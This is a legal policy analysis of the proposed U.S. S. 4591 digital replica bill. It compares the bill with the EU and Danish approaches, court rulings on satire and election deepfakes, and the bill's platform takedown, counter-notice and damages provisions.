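Under S. 4591, a defendant cannot escape liability by disclosing that a replica is unauthorized or computer-generated. This rule makes sense for an album of cloned songs, which competes with the singer even if the cover says they are cloned. But in a documentary, a label affects whether viewers get a false impression, and the exception depends on that. The filmmaker would be using the label to show that the exception covers her, rather than to excuse a violation.

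The bill's wording supports the filmmaker. Under its separate defense for coincidental resemblance, a disclaimer "shall not constitute evidence" of coincidence. The documentary exception has no such sentence, so a judge can infer that Congress meant to allow labels as evidence there. An estate's lawyer would reply that a label that saves the exception is effectively a defense. The filmmaker has the better argument, but a distributor deciding this month whether to buy her film would rather not depend on it.

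Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence stating that a replica does not create a false impression if the work clearly discloses it at or before its first appearance. The sentence should override the rule on disclaimers. It should also require the person who sues to prove a false impression, since the bill does not assign that burden.

A useful notice tells viewers what is artificial and what is not. A caption reading "Bourdain's words, from an email; computer-generated voice" would have solved most of Neville's problem and helped his film by telling viewers that the words were authentic. A general statement in the end credits that the film "uses AI" comes too late and doesn't identify the scene.

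Where the disclosure should appear depends on the film. An opening card is enough for a drama in which a replica plays the lead throughout, or for a series with a cloned narrator if each episode repeats the card. When a reconstructed shot sits between two real ones, the caption should be on the shot itself, because a viewer who knows only that some of the footage is artificial may start to doubt all of it. The statute should state explicitly that a third party who later posts the scene with the caption cropped out is responsible for the omission.

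The sentence should count a label in a filmmaker's favor without requiring one. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached the charity, treating the compelled statement as a content-based regulation of speech. A law that forced every filmmaker to insert a caption would face the same objection. Filmmakers should remain free to omit captions and prove in some other way, perhaps by pointing to the film's obvious artifice, that nobody was misled.

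### The European and Danish models

The European Union relies mainly on disclosure. Article 50(4) of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake partly as content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic", as quoted by Binker Cosen in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker need only disclose that the work contains it, in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

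A studio that recreates a dead singer for a drama could probably comply with a short notice outside the scenes. It is less clear whether a documentary qualifies for this lighter duty. Documentaries are creative works, but a seamless reconstruction is not evidently creative, because viewers take it for a record. Sensibly read, the lighter rule applies when the audience already knows it is watching invention. Neville would have had to disclose the clone under either rule.

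The European rule differs from S. 4591 in who has power over the film. Article 50(4) does not require the maker to get permission, so heirs cannot use it to veto a biography. Public authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The rule therefore does not help a performer who loses work to a labeled replica, and it may not cover the dead, since the definition refers to content resembling "existing persons". Because of *Riley*, an American legislature could not simply copy the rule, but it could use the lighter standard to describe adequate disclosure in a drama.

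Most critics of the Act are writing about its other marking rules. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, on the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argues that the threat behind the law never really materialized and that the burden falls mostly on people who use AI properly. His immediate target is the watermarking of text by AI companies. The criticism applies less strongly to a caption on a fabricated recording of a real person, because that label corrects a specific mistake viewers would otherwise make. But it is a fair warning against labeling everything, since a documentary maker who used AI to remove hiss from a tape should not have to put the same notice on it as on a cloned voice.

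In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a likeness right to copyright law, with a planned start date of March 31, 2026. The proposal would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent until 50 years after the person's death. Like S. 4591, it would cover everyone. It would exempt caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of the powerful or of society, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously harm other people's rights or interests.

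The proposal does not name documentary or biography among its exceptions. A film like *Deepfaking Sam Altman* could count as criticism, but an affectionate portrait of a dead chef is neither satire nor an attack on the powerful, and its maker would probably need the family's consent. S. 4591 is the better model for documentaries. Part of the Danish clause on misinformation is still worth borrowing, because it requires the deception to pose some real danger, not just mislead people about how a sound was made. Under that standard, Bourdain's email would breach the audience's trust but would hardly be a legal wrong.

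### The producers' guidelines

Documentary makers have written their own guidelines for using AI. Stephanie Jenkins, Rachel Antell and Jen Petrucelli founded the Archival Producers Alliance in 2023. It began as Jenkins's idea for an online mailing list and now has more than 500 members, according to Keogan. Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance* reports that Jenkins had discovered producers using AI to make false historical footage and images with little or no disclosure. The Alliance published its guidelines in September 2024 and explained its approach on the PBS standards site in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*.

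The guidelines cover the value of primary sources, transparency, legal questions and the ethics of simulating people. They call for transparency within the production team as well as toward the audience, since an editor can't label a shot as artificial without knowing that it is. The Verge's *Documentarians are weighing the ethics of using AI to create synthetic voices* reports that a draft also asked filmmakers to get consent from human subjects, and mentions Bourdain's cloned voice as a controversial example.

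The most practical idea is the Alliance's recommendation that film productions keep a cue sheet for generated material, as they already do for music, with details such as the software used. Its later tool kit includes a customizable sheet, a chart of what to consider at each stage of production, and advice on legal preparation and distributors' expectations, according to From the Heart Productions. The Producers Guild of America notes that AI material can also affect a film's insurance. Requests for the sheet from distributors or insurers may therefore change filmmakers' habits more than a statute would.

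If the sheet stays with the footage, the director in 2040 could also find out that the Bourdain clip was fake before she built a scene around it, instead of having to cut the scene later or rely on an exception of her own.

A legislature could draw on these guidelines, but it should not turn all of them into law. Asking for consent is a good professional habit, and the makers of most films described here did so. Requiring consent by law, however, would give the subject of a critical film control over whether it gets made. Nor should a statute require compliance with the Alliance's guidelines, because a private group could then change the law by revising them, and a student who posts a history video may never have heard of them.

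The law should also avoid punishing people who keep good records. A cue sheet listing "cloned voice, no license" proves the knowledge that S. 4591 requires for liability, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client not to write it down. Congress could remove the reason for that advice by barring punitive damages against a filmmaker who kept such a record and labeled the replica, even if a court later finds the label was not clear enough.

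## Protecting satire, parody and political speech

A caption helps a documentary because viewers want to know which sounds are real, but it can ruin satire, which often works by fooling people for a moment. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, made this argument about satire in a 2022 brief to the U.S. Supreme Court supporting an Ohio man whom police had arrested over his parody of their department's Facebook page. The Court declined to hear his case, so drafters have to work from its older rulings on parody and lies.

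### *Falwell* and *Alvarez*

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a fake liquor advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, recalled drunken sex with his mother. The ad was marked in small print as not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued for libel, invasion of privacy and emotional distress. The trial judge threw out the privacy claim, which concerned the use of his name and picture. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably have believed the story, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

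The Supreme Court reversed that award without dissent in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover for distress over such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Court rejected Falwell's argument that the parody was too outrageous to deserve protection, because outrageousness has "an inherent subjectiveness" that would let jurors punish speech that offended their tastes. It also held that a speaker's ill will toward a public figure does not remove the protection.

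S. 4591 would give a modern Falwell much the same claim that his trial judge threw out. If *Hustler* published the story today as a video using a digital replica of him, he could sue without proving that anyone believed it or that it upset him. *Hustler* would have to rely on the bill's satire exception or the First Amendment.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that made it a crime to falsely claim to have received the Medal of Honor. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had made that claim at a public meeting. The vote was six to three, but no opinion had a majority. Four justices wrote that falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection, and that the usual remedy for a lie is the truth. Justices Breyer and Kagan applied a more lenient test and reached the same result, partly because valid laws against lying usually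 require proof of a specific harm.

The truth may be a weaker remedy for a fake recording than for a lie like Alvarez's. Anyone could check whether he had a medal, but voters who think they have heard a candidate say something may take her denial as a sign of guilt. This is the best argument for laws against election deepfakes.

### Election deepfake laws in court

The leading case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and it got more than 100 million views on X, according to the conservative site The Post Millennial's *Judge blocks Gavin Newsom's AI censorship bill as violation of First Amendment*. Kohls sued on September 17, 2024, the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 2839.

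AB 2839 made it unlawful, in the 120 days before an election, to distribute with actual malice a deceptive fake of a candidate that was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a label. According to the first order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the state defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm.

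Judge John Mendez blocked enforcement in October 2024 and ruled for Kohls on August 29, 2025. In the final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes to protect elections, but held that the law was vague and did not use the least restrictive means.

The judge objected to the required label, which had to be so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos, effectively banning them. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), from another conservative site, quotes his conclusion that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". A smaller label would have left the video visible but still spoiled jokes that depend on viewers briefly wondering whether it is real.

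Mendez also criticized the law for letting almost anyone sue, which would have allowed a candidate's supporters to harass a comedian with lawsuits even if the candidate did not object. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as content because it covered fakes likely to hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, which can also mislead voters.

He went too far in his 2024 order when he wrote that even knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm are "precisely the types of speech protected by the First Amendment", as quoted in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Judge blocks Newsom’s new ‘anti-parody’ law*. Read literally, this passage would abolish defamation law. *Alvarez* doesn't support it, because the four justices accepted that the law can punish fraud and defamation.

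The injunction protects Kohls and the other plaintiffs, including the satire site the Babylon Bee, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. A comedian who is not a plaintiff could cite the court's reasoning but not rely on the injunction.

California's companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025. He held that Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms, overrode the state law, so he did not need to decide the free speech question. California appealed, and its opponents argued in a March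 2026 brief that the law also violates the First Amendment.

Hawaii's Act 191 applied to advertisements that showed people saying or doing things they had not said or done. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the law's ban on distributing them without a disclaimer "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people vote. That risk standard was a poor choice because most political satire is meant to hurt someone's reputation or change votes.

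The Babylon Bee and a local humorist sued, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the act on January 30, 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), she found that it discriminated by content and also by speaker, because its exemptions gave different speakers different duties. She also held that a compelled disclaimer would change the satirists' message, and that Hawaii had not shown that existing laws were inadequate. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) notes that her injunction is permanent and calls the ruling an important victory for satiric commentary.

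Minnesota's law has fared better in court so far. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without consent, close to an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. She found that Kohls had no standing because his labeled parodies would not fool a reasonable person, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

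In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, Kohls's lawyers describe Minnesota's law as a ban on AI parody of candidates, but the judge read it much more narrowly. A definition based on what a reasonable person would believe can protect obvious parody without a separate exception or a required label, although it gives little protection to a joke that fools people at first.

S. 4591 avoids some of these faults. It requires no label and does not single out fakes that hurt candidates. Only the person depicted, other holders of rights in the replica and, for recording artists, their record companies can sue. But it applies all year, and a politician need not show that anyone was deceived or that the fake harmed her. A satirist would therefore depend much more on the exception than under Minnesota's law.

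### The two qualifiers in S. 4591

S. 4591 exempts satire, parody, criticism and similar speech only if it is "bona fide" and the use of the replica is "consistent with the public interest" in such speech. The second condition could mean that Congress assumes a public interest in genuine satire, so all genuine satire qualifies. A stricter reading would require a judge to decide whether each satirical use of a replica serves the public interest.

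The two readings could lead to different results for a video that President Trump posted in September 2025. In it, a fake Senator Chuck Schumer insults his own party while Representative Hakeem Jeffries stands beside him in a drawn-on sombrero. Jeffries condemned it as bigotry. On the generous reading, the video is probably exempt because it mocks the party's leaders over a political dispute. On the strict reading, Schumer could argue that a bigoted joke does nothing for the public. A judge who agreed would be punishing speech for its offensiveness, which *Falwell* forbids.

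"Bona fide" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "genuine" or "in good faith". The first meaning is mostly harmless because it only excludes false claims of parody, which a judge could reject anyway. The second makes the satirist's motives evidence, which is a problem because many good satirists dislike their targets, as *Hustler*'s publisher disliked Falwell.

Supporters could answer that Congress has used "bona fide" for decades in the equal-time rule, which exempts bona fide newscasts and interviews. But there the phrase only affects whether a broadcaster, usually a company with lawyers, must offer airtime to a rival candidate, while under S. 4591 it could determine whether a teenager owes a senator $5,000.

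In *NO FAKES 2025* (2025), Authors Alliance, which represents writers, criticized nearly identical wording in the previous bill for giving "endless discretion" to platforms and other decision-makers. A coalition letter that year, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act*, similarly objected that speakers would have to guess whether their work was "bona fide" before publishing it.

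In most disputes, the person mocked would be the first to judge whether a video is protected satire. A complaint to a platform must state a good-faith belief that no exception applies, and the platform must then remove the video or risk liability. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, wrote of the 2025 bill that complainants and platforms would determine users' rights. EFF, which opposes S. 4591, adds that the bill does not protect a platform's judgment that something is satire. The text supports that criticism, because a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes material is not a replica owes only actual damages, while no equivalent rule covers a reasonable belief that a replica is satire.

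A judge would interpret the qualifiers only if someone sued. Judges try to read statutes in ways that keep them constitutional, so most would probably choose the generous reading. That would help a defendant with a lawyer, but few people who post jokes online have one.

### Mocking something other than the person depicted

Suppose a comedian clones a famous broadcaster's voice to narrate a city council meeting as if the members were seabirds fighting over a chip. The joke is about the council, but it depends on a voice that people associate with nature programs.

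Copyright law protects parody more readily than satire that borrows from a work to comment on something else. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that a parody has to copy its target, while other satire needs a separate reason to borrow, because the satirist might simply want to avoid "the drudgery in working up something fresh". In 1997 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a book that retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the style of *The Cat in the Hat*, because it did not mock Dr. Seuss.

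S. 4591 lists satire separately from parody and does not require the joke to be about the person depicted, so the seabird sketch should be exempt. But the broadcaster could use the qualifiers to bring back copyright law's distinction between the two, with his lawyer arguing that using the broadcaster's voice to attract attention to a joke about somebody else is not bona fide satire. Drafters should rule out that argument, because political satire often borrows a famous person to attack an institution. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement in which Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks Xavier Becerra as the next governor. Becerra appears mainly so that the advertisement can mock the machine.

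Satire is harder to protect when the imitation replaces the performer's own work. The 2024 comedy special in George Carlin's voice was an hour of jokes about current affairs. It was plainly satire, but hardly any of it was about Carlin, and it could substitute for one of his shows. If a satire clause covers every satirical use of a replica, anyone can keep releasing new hours of a living comedian's act without paying her. The best test for distinguishing this case from the seabird sketch is whether the replica replaces the person's work, regardless of whom the joke is about.

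### Testing the clause on the 2026 dispute

When Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor in September 2026, he asked whether it would cover satire from The Onion or the AI images and videos that Trump shares, according to Raw Story. Marsha Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and described it as a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Her answer doesn't address his objection, because the bill isn't limited to scams, as its exception for satire suggests.

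Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles is a good test of Cruz's worry. Pratt, a former reality television star, ran against incumbent Karen Bass and became known for AI-made videos. He conceded the primary in June 2026, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'It's war'* (2026).

Suppose one of Pratt's videos showed a lifelike Bass in the Joker's makeup, laughing while the city burned. The bill would still cover her replica if viewers could readily identify her and the rest was realistic. Pratt should win, because mocking an official's record in office is satire and criticism on any sensible reading. But Bass could argue that a rival's campaign advertisement is not "bona fide" satire because its purpose is to win votes. Although that argument is weak, a candidate who had to answer it a month before an election might still take the video down.

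Scher (2026) argues in *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop* that the videos got views but not votes. That fits the courts' preference for answering speech with more speech, although Pratt might have lost for other reasons.

Senator Peter Welch of Vermont has the opposite worry. The Cato Institute, which opposes the bill, reports that he told the Judiciary Committee that the law was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because it "was not satire". Even if the advertisement wasn't satire, the bill would not necessarily stop it, because the exception also covers criticism, and an advertisement attacking a member of Congress is usually criticism. To win, Balint would have to show that the advertisement was not bona fide criticism or did not serve the public interest, and Falwell could have made the same arguments against *Hustler*.

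Her case would be stronger if the advertisement made viewers believe she had said something she never said. But the clause has no false-impression condition, so a judge would have to consider deception indirectly, as part of interpreting "bona fide".

Politicians would have many opportunities to use the law. According to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements through October 11, 2026, with $137 million spent on them, though many of these may contain no replica. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate Rebecca Cooke sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over his deepfake advertisements (Walker, 2026, *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*). S. 4591 would let a candidate like her follow the letter with a federal lawsuit. FIRE similarly predicted that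 politicians would use the 2025 bill against journalists who report on replicas of them.

Two other incidents in Los Angeles show why some remedy is still necessary. *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* (Seedorff, 2026) reports that Raman's mayoral campaign filed ethics complaints against a super PAC in October 2026 over an AI voice impersonating her. In December a 23-second clip appeared on X in which a voice like Bass's makes harmful remarks about immigrants. Bass called it a fake that "poses a serious threat to public trust" (*Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online*, 2026). If the clip is a fake, it harms her in a way that the imagined Joker video would not, because listeners may believe she made those remarks.

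### Three wordings for a satire clause

Congress could keep the wording in S. 4591. It could instead copy California's exception, which has neither qualifier. Or it could write a new clause based on *Falwell* and on the harm to performers:

> A replica used in satire, parody, comment or criticism on any subject is exempt, unless it substitutes for a performance that the person gives for a living, or unless the publisher knows or recklessly ignores that a reasonable viewer of the whole work would take it for a genuine recording.

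The table predicts how each would apply to uses without consent.

| Use | S. 4591 | California's wording | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's video of the mayor as the Joker | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| A cloned broadcaster narrating a council meeting as a nature program | Probably exempt, but he can dispute "bona fide" | Exempt | Exempt, because a short sketch replaces none of his work |
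| A serious attack advertisement in which a replica of a congresswoman says things she never said | Uncertain | Probably exempt as criticism | Exempt only if viewers can tell that it is fake, or the publisher reasonably thought they could |
| An unlabeled fake recording of a mayor insulting immigrants | Probably not exempt | Not exempt, unless the maker can show that it is satire | Not exempt if the publisher knew it was fake |
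| An hour of new political stand-up in a living comedian's cloned voice | Uncertain | Probably exempt | Not exempt |

California's wording is the easiest for satirists to use, and it would clearly improve on S. 4591 for political speech. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that a comedian could lose her audience to a replica of herself as long as it told political jokes. The new clause protects her and still allows jokes that borrow a famous voice.

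The White House's recommended exceptions, which RIAA quotes, include parody, satire and "other expressive works protected by the First Amendment". Parody and satire are exempt outright if "protected by the First Amendment" applies only to "other expressive works", but if it applies to the whole list, the wording is as circular as Tennessee's.

The new clause also carries some constitutional risk, because AB 2839 required deception and actual malice too, and Mendez still struck it down. The clause is safer in some respects, since it requires no label and S. 4591 would let only the person depicted and others with rights in the replica sue. But the bill would still award at least $5,000 for each unlawful work without proof of harm. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring public officials and candidates who sue over a deceptive political replica to prove that it harmed them, as Justices Breyer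 and Kagan's opinion in *Alvarez* suggests.

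## Enforcing the law without removing lawful work

Most disputes over online videos never reach a judge, who would have to apply the law's exceptions. When someone complains about a video, an employee or program at the platform decides whether it stays up. A single video earns the platform very little, while leaving up an unlawful one can cost it tens of thousands of dollars under S. 4591. The platform therefore has good reason to remove a lawful documentary after a complaint without checking whether an exception applies.

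### Section 230 and the intellectual property label

Section 230 would probably stop a retired judge from suing a site that showed an invented interview with her, though she could sue the stranger who uploaded it. But the statute does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so copyright owners can still sue platforms. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers state rights of publicity.

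In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued two companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites, alleging that some of the sites displayed stolen photographs of its models. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property laws covers only federal law. It reasoned that state laws vary widely and exposing websites to all of them would defeat Congress's purpose in passing Section 230.

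The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, found that advertisements, including one for a dating service on Facebook, were using a photograph of her from a convenience store's security camera. Two of the three judges held that Pennsylvania's publicity law is a law pertaining to intellectual property, so Section 230 did not protect Facebook.

Residents of California, Montana and Washington, which have replica laws and are in the Ninth Circuit, can sue whoever made a replica but probably not the platform that shows it, because of Section 230. Whether residents of Tennessee, New York and Illinois can sue platforms is less clear. Section 230 can also block a state law that simply orders platforms to remove material, as it did with California's law on election deepfakes.

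S. 4591 avoids the dispute by declaring itself a law pertaining to intellectual property under Section 230. Because the bill would be federal law, that label should work even in the Ninth Circuit. The label would not cover the older state claims that the bill preserves, so courts would keep disagreeing about those.

The Cato Institute objects that the label revives platforms' incentive to remove too much, which Section 230 was meant to eliminate. That is a fair description of the effect, but without some duty on platforms, a victim of an anonymous fake may have nobody to sue and no way to get it removed. The important question is what a platform must do when it receives a complaint, which S. 4591 sets out in some detail.

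### From notice to removal

Suppose the bill has become law, and an independent filmmaker uploads a 90-minute documentary about a dead governor to YouTube. In the film, a labeled replica of the governor's voice reads from his letters for 45 seconds. The governor's daughter, who inherited the replica right, objects to the film because it discusses a bribery scandal. The documentary exception should protect the film.

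She first sends a notice to the platform's designated agent. She must sign it, identify her father, say where the film is and give her contact details. She must also state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that none of the bill's five exceptions for news, documentary, satire and similar uses applies. She does not have to explain that belief or swear to anything in the notice. The bill requires a statement under penalty of perjury only from people who act for someone else, and only about their authority to do so.

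The notice also doesn't have to address the bill's exemptions for libraries and schools. If a university had posted the same replica in a free lecture, the daughter could complain about it without making a false statement, even though the university would not be liable to her. The platform might also be exempt, under a clause that protects companies providing online services to such institutions, but one of its employees would have to spot this.

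The platform must then remove "the work embodying the claimed unauthorized use" as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Here the work is the whole 90-minute documentary, although only 45 seconds of it are synthetic speech. The platform must also take reasonable steps to tell the filmmaker and the daughter promptly. A platform that does all this has a safe harbor, meaning nobody can hold it liable for having shown the film.

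These duties fall mainly on sites and apps that mostly show user-uploaded material, and on music services for songs that users upload. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage companies can opt in by registering an agent. A subscription service that buys its films is normally outside the system and is liable only if it knows of a violation, so the procedure is hardest on filmmakers who publish their own work.

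Under the bill, most defendants are liable only if they have knowledge. The sponsors defend the bill by saying the same of platforms in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. But for platforms that host user uploads, the bill treats a valid notice as enough, so a platform's knowledge may consist only of an angry relative's allegation.

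### Blocking exact copies

After a victim gets a fake removed, someone often uploads it again an hour later. S. 4591 therefore requires the main user-upload platforms to keep out later copies that match the digital fingerprint of the work in the notice. One common fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters. Identical files produce the same string, but changing one pixel produces a completely different one. A platform can choose another technique if that technique is "effectively certain" not to confuse two different pieces of material.

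This duty covers only later uploads that match the work, so a new video that uses the same cloned voice would not be covered. Some critics describe the duty as much broader. The Cato Institute writes that platforms would have to deploy "broad content filters" against all current and future content containing the replica. The bill also expressly disclaims any general duty to monitor, although Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likeness content.

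The critics have a point about cost, because a platform can find exact copies only by checking every new upload against its list of fingerprints. Large companies already do this for other illegal material, but a small forum might have to buy the software. Platforms could also do much more than the bill requires. YouTube already offers some creators a tool that looks for AI-made versions of their faces, and the bill encourages such tools by providing that using them does not by itself give a platform actual knowledge of a violation.

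Even exact matching can block lawful speech, because someone may repost a fraudulent file as evidence of the fraud. Suppose Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, sent a notice about the 23-second clip that she calls a fake. If a reporter later uploaded the identical file with a written post explaining why it sounds artificial, the filter would block her upload even though the news exception covers it. Meanwhile, the person spreading the fake could evade a simple hash match by trimming half a second from the end.

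The bill also doesn't cancel the fingerprint when an uploader successfully objects. If the platform restored the documentary about the governor, it could still block an identical copy uploaded by a history teacher, who would have to file her own objection. Congress should require platforms to delete a fingerprint once they restore the original, and let them exempt an account that plainly reports on the material.

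### Getting a lawful work back

The 2026 bill adds a counter-notice, an uploader's formal objection to a removal. Manatt calls it the most significant change, and Blackburn's office presents it as a protection for free speech.

The filmmaker must sign her counter-notice by hand, in person before a notary. She must state under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith that the platform removed the film by mistake, and briefly explain which exception or defense applies. The wording allows any valid legal defense, so she can rely on the First Amendment as well as the listed exceptions. She must also give her address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court and agree to accept legal papers from the daughter.

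The process is harder for her than for the daughter, who could sign electronically and gave no explanation or sworn statement. A visit to a notary is a small chore for a studio's lawyer, but it may be enough to make a teenager give up when his parody is removed.

Under the U.S. Senate committee text, a platform that receives the counter-notice may restore the film if it "opts to", but it must wait at least 14 days to keep its safe harbor. Law firms have described this step as more generous than it is. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that the content "is restored" if nobody sues within 14 days. CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) reads the bill as requiring restoration within 14 days. The committee text sets no deadline for restoring the film, and a platform that never restores it breaks no rule.

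Copyright law gives platforms a stronger reason to restore what they remove. Under 17 U.S.C. 512(g), a platform that removes material after a complaint is protected from the uploader's claims only if it restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after a proper counter-notice, unless the complainant has sued. Most platforms' terms of service already let them remove whatever they like, so this protection matters less than it seems. Still, restoration is the normal outcome, and the platform does not have to decide who is right. In *Digital Replicas & Judicial Site Blocking*, testimony to a House committee for the software trade group SIIA, Mohr explains that the procedure reflects a view that platforms should not have to judge these disputes.

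S. 4591 also lets the daughter force the platform to take the film down again by filing a federal lawsuit, which costs about $400. No judge has to review the film first. Her only deadline is the bill's general limit of three years from the discovery of a violation, so she could wait until the film attracted attention and then sue. The bill has no rule for restoring the film if the filmmaker wins. In copyright cases, the complainant must sue before the restoration deadline, and a later suit does not automatically remove the work.

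The Los Angeles mayoral primary was on June 2, 2026. If the bill had been in force and a platform had received a counter-notice for one of Spencer Pratt's campaign videos on May 19, the earliest it could safely have restored the video would have been two weeks later, on the day of the vote.

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a challenge to a law that required a state board to approve films before anyone could show them. The Court held that a censor must promptly go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and that any restraint before the judge rules must be brief. Under S. 4591, a private company removes the film instead, but it does so to avoid damages under federal law, and the person whose film is removed may have to wait years for a ruling. Copyright's takedown procedure has survived since 1998, partly because courts treat copyright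 as a special case with its own protections for speech. They might be less tolerant of a new right over voices and faces.

Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the platform to restore the work on the fourteenth day unless a judge orders otherwise. Judges can issue temporary orders within days when the harm is serious, so victims of damaging fakes would still have a fast remedy. The daughter would have to persuade a judge that the documentary is probably unlawful, which would be difficult.

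### What a platform risks by refusing

A platform could instead read the daughter's notice, decide that the film is a documentary and leave it up. The platform would owe nothing if a court later agreed. Otherwise, the amount it owed would depend on whether it had made "a good faith effort to implement" its duties under the notice system.

A platform that made a good-faith effort owes $25,000 for each work. One that didn't owes $5,000 for every unauthorized display, copy, transmission or instance of making the replica available, up to $750,000 for each work. If each viewing counts as a display, a video reaches that cap after 150 viewings, so almost any video that led to a lawsuit would reach it. If actual damages plus the profits from the replica are higher, the platform owes those instead. A platform that has not registered an agent in time is presumed not to have made a good-faith effort.

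For comparison, the maximum statutory damages for deliberate copyright infringement are $150,000 for each work, one fifth of the cap in S. 4591.

The CCIA, a technology trade group, calculates that about 1,300 uploads could cost one service more than $1 billion, according to the Cato Institute. That is nearly right, since at $750,000 per work it would take 1,334 works to pass $1 billion. But the estimate applies only if the service received valid notices about all of the uploads and made no good-faith effort to comply. At the good-faith rate, the same uploads would cost about $33 million, and a service that removed them promptly would owe nothing. The estimate therefore overstates what a careful company would pay, but it does explain why companies will want to avoid appearing careless.

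Smaller sums are enough to change a platform's behavior. Suppose its lawyer is 95 percent sure that a video is lawful satire. Keeping it up carries a 5 percent chance of owing $25,000, an average cost of $1,250 before legal fees, and few videos earn a platform close to that much. The average rises to $37,500 if a judge would consider deliberately refusing to remove the video a failure to make a good-faith effort. The bill leaves this unclear, although it refers to "all applicable obligations", and removal after a notice is one of them.

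NetChoice, a trade group for online companies, says the bill gives platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content aggressively, and the calculation supports that. Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, calls the result a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes speech can silence it by complaining.

If a platform with a registered agent reasonably mistakes a cloned voice for a human impressionist's, it owes only actual damages. That limit does not apply when the platform recognizes the replica and reasonably concludes that an exception applies, even though this judgment is harder and documentaries and satire depend on it.

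Extending the rule to exceptions would improve the bill with fewer drawbacks than any other change Congress could make. Victims would still recover their actual losses. The rule would not protect careless platforms, because the belief would have to be objectively reasonable. Platforms would still save money by removing a video, so they would not defend every filmmaker, but those that wanted to defend their users could do so at an acceptable financial risk.

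### What the filmmaker risks

Under S. 4591, an individual who publishes an unlawful replica would owe at least $5,000 for each work, and a company that is not an online service would owe at least $25,000. Independent filmmakers often set up a company for each film to protect their own savings, which would raise their minimum fivefold. In copyright cases, a judge can award as little as $750 for a work, and sometimes less. The bill would not let judges go below its minimums, even if a filmmaker had good reason to think the documentary exception covered her.

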